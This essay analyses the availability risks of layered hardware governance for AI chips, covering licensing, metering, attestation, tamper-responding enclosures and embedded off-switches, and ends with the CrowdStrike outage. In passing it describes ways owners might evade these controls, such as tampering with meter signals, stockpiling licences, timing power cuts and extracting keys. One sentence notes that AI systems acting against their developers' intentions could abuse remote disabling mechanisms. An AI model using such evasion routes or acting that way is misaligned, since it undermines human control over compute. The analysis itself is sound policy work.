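# Complexity and availability risks of layered hardware governance for AI compute

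## The 2015 complexity argument and the parts of a governance stack

Companies train and run the most capable AI systems on specialised processors called AI chips, installed by the thousand in data centres. Governments already restrict the export of the fastest ones. Some researchers and legislators want to go further and build rules into the chips themselves. Such a chip would run only with a current licence, count its own use, report what it is running, and reject altered firmware, which is the low-level code stored on a device that runs before and beneath the operating system. A governance stack combines these four functions, called licensing, metering, attestation and secure firmware, to control whether and how an AI chip may run.

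Chips attract this attention because they are physical objects, which nobody can copy and send abroad like data or algorithms, and because a handful of companies supply them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a report from a workshop of hardware-security, machine-learning and policy researchers, gives both reasons and warns that false alerts from such mechanisms could interrupt training. A false alert, a late licence or a faulty counter could each cause a wrongful stop, which is a halt or slowdown of a chip whose owner has done nothing wrong.

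It is hard to say how often this would happen, because the more ambitious parts of the stack do not yet exist in working form. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates both on-chip metering and hardware off-switches as still needing research and development. Any estimate therefore has to draw on related fields, of which encryption policy has the most developed warning against building government controls into technology.

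### The argument of 2015

In late 2014 and early 2015 James Comey, then director of the FBI, and David Cameron, then British prime minister, called for exceptional access, a built-in way for government to read encrypted data. Fifteen computer scientists and security specialists responded in *Keys under doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015), judging the proposals unworkable in practice. Many of the fifteen had already examined an earlier version of the idea, "key recovery", in which a third party keeps the means to decrypt messages for the police. Their work appeared in *The Risks Of "Key Recovery," "Key Escrow," And "Trusted Third-Party" Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 1998), the second edition of a 1997 report. The report found such systems less secure, more costly and harder to use than systems without key recovery. It traced much of the trouble to three demands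 that governments made and commercial customers did not: access without the user's knowledge, adoption in all encryption, and near-immediate delivery at any hour.

The 2015 paper raises three general objections to exceptional access: it reverses good practice, such as deleting keys after use; it creates stores of keys that thieves can target; and it adds complexity. The complexity argument starts from the claim that every new feature can interact with existing features and create a weakness that none of them has alone. The number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of features. Ten features make 45 pairs, and an eleventh adds ten more. Testing each feature separately will miss a flaw that needs two of them.

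The paper's main example is TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. The Heartbleed bug, which left 17% of websites open to data theft, fits this premise poorly because it came from a single missing check in the code. It supports the simpler point that large programs contain mistakes. The TLS flaws that grew out of old US limits on exporting strong encryption fit the premise better. Website operators kept outdated options available for customers with outdated software, and the flaws remained after the limits had ended.

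The next premise is that "complex or nearly contradictory requirements yield brittle, often insecure solutions," as Abelson and colleagues write. A door lock has a simple requirement and allows a simple solution. Exceptional access requires a system to shut out everyone except thousands of police agencies in many countries, and to preserve keys that sound practice would destroy.

Secrecy makes matters worse because police would normally use exceptional access without the target's knowledge, and a function that must stay hidden in use is difficult to test. Users also cannot report faults in a function they do not know exists. Unknown intruders exploited a wiretapping function in a Greek telephone network for ten months before anyone noticed.

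The last premise, about repair, comes from a discussion of locked smartphones. A manufacturer that had to unlock phones for the police would need to authenticate each request and tie the response to one device. The paper calls these requirements hard to meet, "especially for devices that will not even boot without a valid key". Meeting them would probably mean changing security hardware or the software that drives it, and fixing glitches in hardware already in use is expensive and often infeasible. This passage is the closest the paper comes to describing a governed AI chip, which would also need a valid key to start. But the passage is about getting data out of a phone, and the paper does not discuss what happens to an owner whose phone wrongly refuses to boot.

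Near the end, Abelson and colleagues compare exceptional access with a rule that all aircraft must be controllable from the ground. They argue that such a rule might help in a hijacking or with a suicidal pilot, but that working through the design reveals so much technical and operational complexity, cost and risk that nobody takes the idea seriously. The comparison suits a governance stack better than it suits encryption, because a governance stack, like ground control, gives an outsider the power to override a working machine. However, the paper does not support the comparison with an engineering study of aircraft. Halting a chip also does not directly endanger lives as disabling an aircraft in flight would, although important services may depend on the chip.

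All four premises point towards more flaws, but none gives a rate. The paper concedes that the power grid and the financial system function reliably on complex software. Such an argument can justify suspicion of a new control and a demand for detailed specifications before anyone legislates, but it cannot by itself show how often a particular control will fail.

### Four layers on a chip

Secure firmware is the lowest layer. Firmware is privileged code that can read, change or halt everything running above it, so whoever controls it controls the chip. The usual protection is secure boot, which lets a device start only with firmware signed by an approved key. The manufacturer signs each version with a private key and builds the matching public key into the chip. The public key can verify signatures but cannot produce them. Rollback protection uses a one-way counter to block firmware older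 than a set version, so an owner cannot reinstall an old release with a known security hole. This layer is ordinary commercial technology. Nvidia's H100 data-centre chip has secure boot and carries keys from the factory, as Ansari notes, and personal computers have similar checks.

Metering means measuring a chip's use. A meter could track quantities such as clock cycles (the ticks that pace a processor), arithmetic operations, bytes moved to memory and energy drawn. Many current chips already count several of these, but engineers built the counters to find faults in programs, and firmware can access them. A meter therefore depends on the layer below it, because an owner who can load altered firmware may be able to reset or hide the count. For that reason, Ansari considers repurposed counters the cheapest form of metering but also the weakest against a determined opponent.

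Remote attestation is a signed report from a device stating what hardware it is and what code it is running. The chip signs the report with a stored private key that its owner cannot read, and a distant verifier checks the signature. Google uses on-chip mechanisms of this type to confirm that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres, according to *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a study from the Washington think tank CNAS. The signature shows which chip produced the report but not whether the contents are true, because firmware gathers them and any usage figure comes from the meter. If an owner extracts the key, a different chip can answer in the first one's place.

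Licensing is the top layer and uses the others to control whether the chip can run. A licence is a signed permission to do a certain amount of work or to run for a certain time. When it runs out, the chip shuts down or continues at reduced capacity until a new one arrives. Licensing needs the meter to measure when the allowance is used up, and the firmware to check the signature and impose the limit. It needs attestation only if the issuer wants to see a satisfactory report before renewing. An offline licence, a signed file that one chip checks without a network connection, can work without attestation. The layers may also share parts. In the design CNAS sketches, one security module checks the firmware and, where the rules require it, the licence, and blocks the chip if either is out of date.

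Each layer enlarges the attack surface, the set of points at which an attacker can supply input to a system. Licence files, firmware updates and requests for attestation reports are all such points. Legitimate input arrives by the same routes and can be late or malformed, so each layer also adds ways for the system to fail by accident.

The designer chooses what a chip does when a check itself breaks. The check fails closed if the chip stops, and fails open if the chip carries on. A chip that refuses to run because its licence has expired is working as intended, but if it stops because the check cannot read a valid licence, the check has failed closed.

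| Layer | Example of a fault | If it fails closed | If it fails open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure firmware | The chip cannot complete its signature check | The chip does not start | The chip starts with unchecked code |
| Metering | The counter returns an impossible value | The chip treats its allowance as spent | The chip runs uncounted |
| Attestation | A network fault blocks the report | The verifier treats the chip as non-compliant | The verifier accepts the chip unseen |
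| Licensing | The issuer's service is down at renewal | The chip stops when the old licence ends | The chip runs on past its licence |

Enforcement pushes designers towards failing closed, because if a broken check lets the chip run, an owner can escape the rules by breaking the check. O'Gara and colleagues apply this logic to location checks, which estimate a chip's position from how quickly it answers a signal. They suggest that where slow answers leave the position uncertain, a regulator could assume that the chip is in a forbidden place. However, the slow answers might come from a congested network. Reducing the chip's capacity instead of halting it, or allowing a grace period, would soften the effect of such errors, but a cheat could exploit either measure.

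### How far the analogy reaches

The three government demands that Abelson and colleagues identified in the 1990s are a fair first point of comparison, and a governance stack makes a milder version of each. One demand was universal adoption. In the 2015 paper, they expected exceptional access to involve hundreds of thousands of developers, any of whom could make a mistake. High-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, according to a figure cited by O'Gara and colleagues, and Nvidia dominates their design. The number of designers is rising, since Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI all have chip projects, but it is still tiny compared with the number of app developers. A few well-funded teams can also afford testing that a small software company cannot.

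The record of telephone switches weakens this reply. Several countries legally require manufacturers to build wiretapping functions into switches, which come from a small group of specialised firms. Abelson and colleagues describe telecommunications as a simpler environment, with similar technologies and more resources for managing flaws. Yet they report that when the US National Security Agency (NSA) examined switches built for wiretapping, it found security problems in every one submitted for testing. The evidence is thin, since it rests on a private communication in 2011 from Richard George, a former technical director at the agency, to Susan Landau, one of the paper's fifteen authors. The paper does not say how many switches the agency tested or how serious the problems were, and it gives no result for switches without the wiretapping function, which may have had problems too. Still,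 the finding is a reason not to assume that a concentrated industry will get a mandated feature right. Concentration also creates a risk of correlated failure, because when one company's firmware runs on a large share of the world's AI chips, one mistake can make many devices fail at once.

The analogy is weakest on secrecy. A chip's owner would know that it needs a licence and would notice at once if it stopped working. CNAS argues that on-chip governance needs neither secret monitoring nor back doors, and recommends that the US government pay outsiders to look for flaws. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for location checks on exported chips, likewise distinguishes them from the Clipper chip, the NSA's encryption device of the 1990s. Researchers soon found a flaw in Clipper's built-in government access. Open testing helps but guarantees little, since the flaw in the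 published Needham-Schroeder protocol took 17 years to find.

Some proposed defences would also give up part of the benefit. Because the attacker may be the chip's owner, with physical access and unlimited time, O'Gara and colleagues suggest that several tamper defences should check and trigger one another, so that an attacker cannot take the system apart and study each piece alone. An honest tester would face the same obstacle. This design deliberately creates the condition described in the first premise of the 2015 argument, and if the tamper response erases keys or permanently disables the chip, an unforeseen interaction could destroy working hardware. In the same workshop report, O'Gara and colleagues recommend examining the system across its layers and in combination, by exhaustive testing or by formal verification (mathematical proof that a design meets its specification), but they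 expect that proving every component under all relevant conditions would be infeasible.

A licensing scheme also doesn't need a stored key that can open everyone's messages. According to the 1998 report, stealing the key of an authority that only signs certificates leads directly to forged certificates, while stealing a recovery agent's keys could expose every user's secrets. A licence-signing key is similar to the certificate authority's key. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) points out that a thief could use it to issue licences that look authentic. The controls would then stop working, but no confidential data would leak. The key that signs firmware is more dangerous, because altered firmware would pass as genuine and run as privileged code. Chip makers already hold such keys, even without a governance stack.

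Losing a key would do more harm under licensing than under key recovery. A recovery agent that lost its keys would leave the police unable to read messages, but everyone else would carry on as before. If a licence issuer lost its signing key, every chip that depended on it would stop once its allowance ran out. The issuer could keep copies of the key, but each copy would increase the risk of theft.

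Issuing chip licences is also less urgent than giving police access to data. Abelson and colleagues object that police demands for fast access rule out storing keys offline or splitting them among several holders, which are the usual protections for valuable secrets. A licence issuer could use both, because licences can go out weeks ahead. But both slow down renewal, and a chip that fails closed can wait only as long as its remaining allowance lasts. Shorter licences give the regulator more control but leave less time to recover from a fault at the issuer.

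The premise about repair applies almost unchanged to AI chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that makers usually cannot fix hardware-level vulnerabilities after manufacture, although they can fix some in firmware, and that replacing chips with defective security features could mean replacing millions of expensive parts. AI chips have short working lives, however. O'Gara and colleagues assume about three years of use, or a new generation every two years, and expect makers to correct known weaknesses in the next model. This turnover gives some protection against a weakness that attackers may exploit one day, but it does little for an operator whose chips have already stopped working.

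The requirements of a governance stack contradict each other, but less severely than those in encryption. The stack must stop chips whose owners are trying hard to keep them running, and must never stop the rest. A sealed enclosure that keeps an owner from tampering also keeps the owner's technicians from making repairs. Location checks need contact with outside servers, but some AI developers want to cut their data centres off from outside networks for security. Engineers can trade these aims against one another, and offline licences are one attempt to do so. They have much less room to compromise in encryption, where the conflict is between deleting a key and keeping it.

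The largest difference is the kind of harm. Exceptional access threatens confidentiality, and the 2015 paper says little about machines that stop working. It cites the US health insurance website healthcare.gov, which could serve only a tiny percentage of its users in its first days, as evidence that large systems are hard to build, and it asks how many extra keys a device could hold before it slowed down unacceptably. The 1998 report lists damage to the "proper operation" of a system among the risks but does not elaborate. Critics of chip controls have since raised availability risks, mostly by assertion. CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes*, an opinion piece about a bill on shutting down AI systems, acknowledges that Clipper endangered confidentiality while a kill switch endangers availability. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors No Kill Switches No Spyware*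 calls kill switches single points of failure, but the company would have to build them and has a commercial interest in whether they are required. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which broadly favours governing AI through chips, warns more specifically that malicious actors, or AI systems acting against their developers' intentions, could use a remote disabling mechanism to attack computing infrastructure, causing large financial losses and in some cases endangering human life. It concludes that such mechanisms may be warranted only where the expected harm from AI is extremely high.

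Those warnings are about deliberate misuse, but a governance stack can also do harm without an attacker. A flaw in exceptional access does nothing until someone finds and uses it, whereas a flaw in a check that fails closed can stop a chip during normal operation, when a counter reaches an unexpected value or a renewal does not arrive. If a stack and an encryption system had the same number of flaws, more of the stack's flaws would probably cause trouble. They should also be found sooner, because owners notice dead chips immediately, and a visible fault is easier to correct than a silent leak. That helps less if the failed check also blocks the firmware that would load a new licence or a corrected update, because someone may then have to visit the machine.

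## Licence-controlled chips as designed on paper

Three published designs describe in some detail how a licensed AI chip would work. The first changes only the chip's firmware, the second adds another processor and a sealed enclosure, and the third builds thousands of separate licence checks into the silicon. The designs show how an honest owner's chip might stop working, but not how often this would happen.

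### The firmware design, step by step

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a minimal form of offline licensing that a manufacturer could deliver as a firmware update to chips customers already own. Petrie thought engineers could build a proof of concept in about three months and a sturdier version in six. The first of the four design objectives is to be unobtrusive to owners with regulatory approval.

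Each licence contains a number of clock cycles, the identity of one chip, and a licence number. Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they closely track running time. The aim was only to switch chips on or off, so the meter did not have to distinguish between kinds of work.

The design starts with secure boot, so if a firmware file is corrupted, it fails the signature check and the chip won't boot. Any chip with secure boot already carries that risk, but licensing changes the effect of rollback protection. Because the old firmware has no licence check, Petrie wants owners to advance the one-way counter when they install the new version, which makes the old one permanently unusable. If the licensing release then crashes under some workload, administrators can't reinstall the previous version, as they normally would after a bad update, and have to wait for the manufacturer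 to sign a newer one.

Once it has booted, the chip searches its non-volatile memory, which keeps its contents without power, for a licence that passes four tests. Each test has an innocent way to fail:

- The device identity must match. A data centre with 10,000 chips handles 10,000 different files at each renewal, and a script that pairs them wrongly leaves chips holding licences meant for their neighbours. So does a technician who swaps a failed board without telling the issuer.
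- The licence number must be higher than any the chip has used. If the owner loads number 12 before number 11, number 11 becomes worthless. If the issuer sends number 1,200 by mistake, the chip will then reject number 13 and everything else up to 1,200.
- The allowance must be reasonable, which for Petrie means, for instance, not negative. If the programmer also sets an upper limit, a regulator who later issues longer licences to spare owners trouble may exceed it.
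- The signature must match the regulator's public key, which the manufacturer embeds in the firmware. When the regulator changes keys, chips with old firmware will reject new licences, and chips with new firmware will reject old licences still in store, unless the firmware accepts both keys for a while.

If no licence is valid, the chip reports this, requests more licences and does no computing until a valid one arrives. It can still accept a licence file in this state, so no one has to visit the machine if only the licence is faulty.

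When a licence passes, the chip records it as used and then adds the allowance to its meter. This order favours the regulator, because if the power fails between the two steps, the owner loses the licence and gets no allowance. O'Gara and colleagues warn that an attacker could time a power loss to leave a counter improperly updated. A grid fault can also happen at that moment by chance. The gap between the two steps is short, but after a site-wide power cut every chip passes through it at about the same time, perhaps while the supply is still unstable.

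The chip then works normally while the meter counts down. Owners could tamper with the signal wires to make the meter read low. The proposed defence is to compare several readings. Petrie argues that this will deter tampering only if a failed comparison triggers something destructive, such as cancelling the rest of the current licence. A drifting clock or a faulty sensor on an honest owner's chip would look the same as tampering and bring the same penalty.

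A single false alarm of this kind wastes at most one licence. A lasting fault could waste every stored licence, because a chip with an empty meter automatically looks for the next one. It would load that licence, fail the comparison again, discard the allowance and repeat the process with the next. The published control flow has no step that breaks this loop, though a programmer could easily add one.

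The chip halts when its licensed allowance reaches zero. Petrie suggests storing several licences so that work can continue without interruption, which also protects the owner against an outage at the issuer. But Petrie also lists stockpiling as an attack, because an owner with a large store could keep running long after the regulator stopped issuing licences. Petrie therefore suggests that regulators demand proof of use before sending more. A store large enough to carry an honest owner through a three-week outage would also let a banned owner keep computing for three more weeks.

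### How long the licences last

Petrie's example licence permits 10<sup>15</sup> clock cycles, but Petrie gives no clock speed. An owner running the chip continuously would need a new licence about every 6.8 days at 1.7 gigahertz (1.7 billion cycles a second), or about every 5.8 days at 2 gigahertz.

The chip must record which licences it has used, and ordinary flash memory is unsuitable because an owner could restore an earlier copy of the record. Petrie prefers eFuses, links that the chip can blow electrically but never restore. Each used licence would take one fuse bit, and Petrie guesses that a chip might have "10s or 100s" to spare. A chip with 100 spare bits that used the example licence and never lost power would run out of bits after 579 to 681 days. To last three years, it would need 160 to 190 bits.

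Petrie proposes solving the shortage by making each licence larger, which works for a chip that stays on. For 100 licences to last three years, each would have to cover eleven days, or about 1.9 × 10<sup>15</sup> cycles at 2 gigahertz. The regulator would then have to wait longer for a refusal to take effect.

Larger licences do nothing about power cuts, however. In this design a chip loses its unused allowance whenever it loses power, so every restart takes a new licence and another fuse bit. A chip with 100 spare bits can start work at most 100 times in its life, however generous the licences are. With the example licence, the effect is severe:

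| How often the chip loses power | Licences used | How long 100 fuse bits last |
|---|---|---|
| Never | One every 5.8 to 6.8 days | 19 to 22 months |
| Once a week | Two a week, because one falls just short of seven days | 50 weeks |
| Once a day | One a day | 100 days |

An owner in the last row would have used only about a sixth of the computing the regulator had approved. When the bits ran out, the chip would stop, even if the owner had a valid licence ready to use, and stay stopped until the manufacturer released firmware that kept the record some other way.

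O'Gara and colleagues describe one alternative to fuses, a counter that sits in fast memory and copies itself to flash at intervals, perhaps hourly. A capacitor holds enough charge to save the last value when power fails, so a restart would use up little or no allowance and no fuse. The chip cannot make the regular copies much more often, because frequent writing wears out flash. The designer must also stop the owner from writing to that flash, the difficulty that led Petrie to use fuses.

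Petrie proposes a different scheme for chips without spare secure memory. Each time the chip starts, it generates a request containing random data, which the owner sends to the regulator to sign. The chip needs no record of past licences because an old approval will never match a new request. For the same reason, it cannot restart using stored licences. After a power cut, each machine needs a new signature from the regulator before it can do any work, so recovery depends on the licence server, even though nobody would notice an outage of that server on a normal day.

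Ansari describes a milder version from the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, in which an unlicensed chip drops to 1% of its performance instead of halting. This resembles Intel On Demand, which sells access to features already present in a processor. For training a large model, 1% is hardly better than nothing, but it might let an operator save work and find out what had gone wrong.

### A second processor in a sealed enclosure

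The firmware design offers limited protection against an owner with good laboratory equipment. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, are meant to withstand attacks by governments. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) gives an overview, and *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) covers the engineering. An auxiliary "guarantee processor" sits between the AI chip and the outside world, inspects the data passing in and out, and can block work that breaks a rule, such as a limit on the computing that goes into one model. A tamper-proof enclosure surrounds the chip and the processor.

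Petrie and Aarne set 25 design goals, and two of them concern wrongful stops. False positives in tamper detection or rule checks should be infrequent, and the system should have minimal effect on hardware reliability. They give no number for either goal, though they do give rough thresholds for cost. An increase of 1–2% would count as significant in typical scenarios, 5% if regulation required the system, and 20% if it had high-level political support. An engineer could test a design against the cost figures but couldn't tell from "infrequent" whether one false alarm per chip per decade would be acceptable.

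The guarantee processor can stop a healthy chip in several ways, one of which is by breaking. All data passes through it, so its failure cuts off the chip behind it. Ansari calls it a single point of failure and adds that nobody has published an estimate of how much routing everything through it reduces performance. Petrie and Aarne suggest installing three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and letting the majority decide, so that one faulty unit could neither stop the chip nor release it. They note that using several suppliers may also make it more likely that a single compromised processor could sabotage the chip.

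Petrie and colleagues propose that the guarantee processor block the chip unless the owner installs a firmware update at regular intervals, for example every three months. The authorities could shorten or lengthen the interval as circumstances change. An operator who distrusts a new release would normally wait for others to try it first. Under this rule, the operator could wait only until the deadline, and would then have to install the update or lose the use of the chip.

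If the guarantee processor measures a licence by calendar time, the licence runs down while the chip sits in a warehouse or repair shop, and it may expire before the chip is back in use. A cycle counter avoids this, but Petrie and Aarne point out that an owner could leave chips idle to save up permitted use.

Rule checks can go wrong even when all the hardware works. One option in the paper is to classify workloads automatically from power use, memory patterns and traffic between chips. Such a classifier will sometimes mistake permitted work for forbidden work, and the developer may be unwilling to reveal the workload to clear it. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the developer could instead reproduce the error on a different, harmless workload. That would help to correct the classifier, but the original job would have to wait. They also describe a software framework that cannot express forbidden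 operations, which would avoid false positives but require developers to change how they work.

Petrie and colleagues have a partial answer to lapsed licences, which they call a baseline ruleset. A chip whose licence had expired would fall back to a restricted mode that no authority could revoke, which might allow small clusters or workloads already approved as safe. This is the most owner-friendly feature in any of the three designs. Its drawback falls mainly on the regulator. Nobody can force an owner to install a correction, so a cheat could keep using a loophole in the baseline rules, whereas an honest owner stopped by a bug would presumably install the fix.

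#### Tamper response and false alarms

The enclosure can do more lasting harm. Its sensors might measure the electrical resistance of a mesh embedded in the walls, or how radio waves reflect inside, and others could detect lasers, radiation, voltage glitches and sudden temperature changes. Besides wiping its secret keys, the system could destroy the chip. Petrie and Aarne list three ways to do this: releasing a surge of voltage from charged capacitors, permanently closing thousands of antifuses (links that start open), and burning into the chip's surface with a thin layer of nanothermite, a reactive material.

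Petrie and colleagues specify that the tamper response must be self-contained and separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody can trigger it remotely. A hacker or hostile government that gained control of the licensing system therefore could not destroy chips by sending them a message. However, Petrie and colleagues describe a general operating licence as effectively a remote off-switch, since an authority can still disable a chip by declining to renew its licence. The tamper response also has to react within milliseconds, which leaves nobody time to cancel a false alarm.

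False alarms become more likely as the enclosure becomes more secure. Petrie and Aarne suggest a network of sensors, each able to trigger the response independently, so that attackers have no single point to disable. If any one sensor can destroy the chip, their error rates add up. If twenty sensors each misfired once in a thousand years, the enclosure would misfire about once in fifty years, and a site with 10,000 enclosures would lose about 200 chips a year. These rates are invented for illustration, and nobody has published real ones for AI chips in such enclosures.

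AI chips are also difficult to enclose. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so air or coolant has to cross the security boundary, and a failed pump would cause the kind of rapid temperature change that some of the sensors are meant to detect. The sensors need a battery to work while the chip is unplugged, so designers must again choose whether a flat battery leaves the enclosure unguarded (failing open) or counts as an attack (failing closed).

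The repair problem grows with the size of the enclosure. An enclosure around a whole rack is quicker to design than a small one around each chip, but it seals in more parts that can fail. If each chip had a 1% chance of failing in a year, a sealed rack of 72 would have about an even chance of containing a failed chip after a year. Petrie and Aarne propose including spare chips. They expect this to work better where chips connect through central switches, as in Nvidia's 72-chip racks, than in the grid layout of Google's processors, where one failed chip disrupts the routes between others.

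Much of this risk disappears if the enclosure only has to show that someone has opened it. Seals and cameras need no self-destruct mechanism and probably no battery, and a false alarm leads to an inspection instead of a destroyed chip. Petrie and Aarne consider such tamper-evident enclosures sufficient for verifying how owners have used their chips, and their development plan puts them first. Destroying the chip is necessary only when the rules must bind an owner who is prepared to defy them openly. Honest owners therefore face the highest risk under the most ambitious use of the technology, such as enforcing a treaty against a state that has decided to break it.

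### Thousands of locks on one chip

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes that manufacturers scatter thousands of small "security blocks" across the chip instead of heavily guarding one check. Each block generates a random number, which is sent through the owner to the issuer. The issuer signs a licence for that number, and the block verifies the signature and raises its own allowance. The allowance falls with each operation, and at zero the block halts the piece of logic it controls. To run the chip without a licence, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

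One stuck block among thousands is enough to spoil the chip's work, even for an honest owner. Petrie assigns each block a simple but critical task, such as addition or routing data, and observes that if any local part of an AI chip is broken, the overall computation will be faulty. The paper presents this as an obstacle to attackers, but it also applies to a block that fails by itself. It specifies neither spare blocks nor any tolerance for a failed one. A chip with a failed block may also produce wrong results instead of halting.

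The scale of the requirement is easy to work out. For a chip with 10,000 blocks to have less than a 1% chance of a stuck block in a year, each block must have less than about a one-in-a-million chance of sticking. That sounds forbidding, but AI chips already depend on huge numbers of parts. At 40,000 transistors each, 10,000 blocks add 400 million transistors to the 80 billion in Nvidia's H100, or 0.5%. If random defects strike all transistors alike, the blocks should raise the rate of hardware failure by only about that proportion. (Ansari thinks 40,000 transistors a tight budget once the block includes defences against the measurement and glitching attacks familiar from smartcards, so the true share may be higher.)

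Design flaws and missing licences are more serious because they can affect every block or every chip at once. Petrie acknowledges that flaws in the blocks could prevent legitimate use, but expects the techniques that work for a chip's other circuits to deal with them. The size of the signature check partly supports this view, since it needs only about 9,000 logic gates and is therefore a good candidate for mathematical proof. But a chip's other circuits do not need regular messages from an outside authority to keep working, so testing them gives engineers no experience of that dependence.

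To estimate how often random numbers might repeat, Petrie assumes a million chips with a thousand blocks each, and two licences per block per day. At that rate, an issuer would sign two billion licences a day, or about 23,000 a second. Further circuits on the chip must carry each licence to the right block. Petrie notes that these circuits need less security, since the blocks' security does not depend on anything outside them. But the circuits must be very reliable, because a chip with 10,000 blocks stays locked if even one block does not receive its licence.

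Power cuts cause the same problem in the main design as in the 2024 request scheme. Each time a block powers on, it has an allowance of zero and a new random number, so earlier licences no longer work. Petrie recommends licences that last for days, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices if the network fails. Long licences protect chips that stay on, but a data centre that lost power and its network connection in the same storm would have to restore power, and then either restore the connection or send someone with a storage device, before any chip could work.

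One variant replaces the random number with a block identity and a running count, which would in principle let the issuer sign licences ahead of time, but it is again limited by one-way memory. Petrie allots 2,000 antifuse bits to each block for daily licences over five years. Daily use takes 1,825 bits and leaves 175 for restarts, or 35 a year, a much larger margin than the firmware design's fuse budget allows. Another variant uses no cryptography and reveals part of a stored secret with each licence, so frequent restarts would make the lock easier to guess rather than stop the chip.

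Petrie recommends mixing several of these designs on one chip so that no single weakness defeats them all. The chip needs every type of security block to approve, so a bug in any one design can stop it. This redundancy helps only the regulator, whereas a second power supply makes a server more reliable because either supply can run it alone.

Where the regulator's public key is stored determines whether chips can recover if the signing key is lost. In the firmware design, the manufacturer could sign a new release containing a new public key, and stopped chips could work again. In the embedded design, the public key is part of the circuit, which makes tampering harder but means the key can't be replaced. This would also be a problem if the signature method became obsolete. Petrie accepts that destroying all copies of the signing keys would disable the chips permanently, and recommends keeping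 encrypted backups in several regions and using different keys for different batches of chips, which would limit the loss of a key to one batch.

### How mature the parts are

In April 2026, Ansari rated 20 governance mechanisms as currently deployable, near-term, requiring research and development, or speculative. Most of the parts described here require research and development, meaning that they are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. This category includes metering, off-switches, flexHEG and hardware-enforced licensing. Remote disablement is in the same category technically but is politically speculative, because many states would not accept a foreign power being able to switch off their chips. Attestation is the most advanced. A version built on existing commercial hardware is near-term, but one that could withstand a government with physical access to the chip still needs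 research.

These ratings sit awkwardly with Petrie's estimate of six months for robust licensing firmware. They do not quite contradict it, since Ansari has no separate entry for licensing by firmware alone, and Petrie accepted weaker protection in exchange for speed. For on-chip metering, Ansari repeats the CNAS estimate of 18 months to four years of development and a further four years to reach enough of the world's chips. Most components of the three designs fail closed when a check breaks, and several can also fail open:

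| Component | What it trusts | What happens when it breaks | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware licence check | The manufacturer's firmware, the regulator's key and the record of used licences | Closed: no computing until a licence passes | Hardware-enforced licensing requires research and development |
| Fuse record | A supply of unused fuses | Closed: no further licences once the fuses run out | No separate rating |
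| Cycle meter with comparison | Readings that agree with one another | Closed if they disagree; open if all of them stall together | Requires research and development |
| Attestation of licence use | The chip's private key and a working link to the verifier | Closed if the issuer withholds renewal; open if it renews without a report | Near-term on commercial hardware; research and development for resistance to states |
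| Guarantee processor | Its own firmware, its clock and the data it sees | Closed, softened where a baseline ruleset applies | Requires research and development |
| Tamper-responding enclosure | Its sensors and battery | Closed, perhaps permanently, after a false alarm; open if the sensors die unnoticed | Requires research and development, as part of flexHEG |
| Embedded security block | Its random numbers, a hard-wired key and an issuer within reach | Closed: one stuck block spoils the computation; open if the random numbers repeat | Requires research and development |

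## The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

None of the three designs has a record of running on customers' chips, so evidence about accidental stops must come from other products with similar privileges. On 19 July 2024 a faulty file from CrowdStrike, a US cybersecurity company, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and left many unable to restart. Customers had willingly installed the company's Falcon software to protect their machines against intruders. Like governance firmware, Falcon has enough privilege to halt the machine it runs on, and it receives frequent instructions from a remote organisation.

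### How one file crashed the machines

Falcon's sensor, the software installed on each customer's computer, includes a driver that runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), running in the kernel lets a security product see activity across the whole machine and block what it finds, for example by stopping malware before it reaches the disk. The driver loads early in start-up so that it can catch malware that starts before ordinary programs do.

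Some detection rules come inside a new version of the sensor, which must pass Microsoft's certification programme and a long series of tests. Others arrive as data in numbered "channel files", so that CrowdStrike can respond to a new kind of attack without changing kernel code. A component called the Content Interpreter reads these files and compares their patterns with the computer's activity.

In February 2024, version 7.11 of the sensor added a template for detecting attacks that misuse named pipes, which Windows programs use to exchange data. The template defined 21 input fields, but the sensor code supplied only 20 values.

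Nothing went wrong for five months, because every rule based on the template had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the 21st field, so the interpreter never had to look up the missing value. On 19 July CrowdStrike added two rules to Channel File 291, and one of them had a specific pattern in the 21st field.

The crash came the next time Windows notified the sensor about communication between programs. The interpreter read the 21st place in a list of 20, an error called an out-of-bounds read, and found a number that wasn't a valid memory address. It checked only that the number was not zero, then tried to read from that address. Windows closes an ordinary program that makes this mistake and keeps running, but it halts the whole machine when a kernel driver makes it. On restarting, the computer loaded the driver, read the same file from the disk and crashed again.

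CrowdStrike had tested the template before using it and had checked the new rules before sending them out. The mismatch got past every step:

| Step | Why the mismatch got through |
|---|---|
| Building the sensor | The build tools did not compare the number of fields in the template with the number of inputs in the code |
| Automated tests of the template | All 12 test cases had a wildcard in the 21st field |
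| Stress test | The test rule matched any value |
| First rules sent to customers | They had a wildcard in the 21st field too |
| Content Validator, which checks new rules before release | It assumed that the sensor would supply 21 inputs |
| Content Interpreter, on the customer's computer | It did not check the length of the list before reading from it |

The validator's decision would have been right for a sensor with 21 inputs, and the actual sensor worked with any rule that needed only 20. This resembles the interactions that Abelson and colleagues warned about in 2015. But the missing length check was also an elementary mistake by itself, like the one behind Heartbleed. With that check, which CrowdStrike added six days after the outage, the bad rule would at worst have failed to work.

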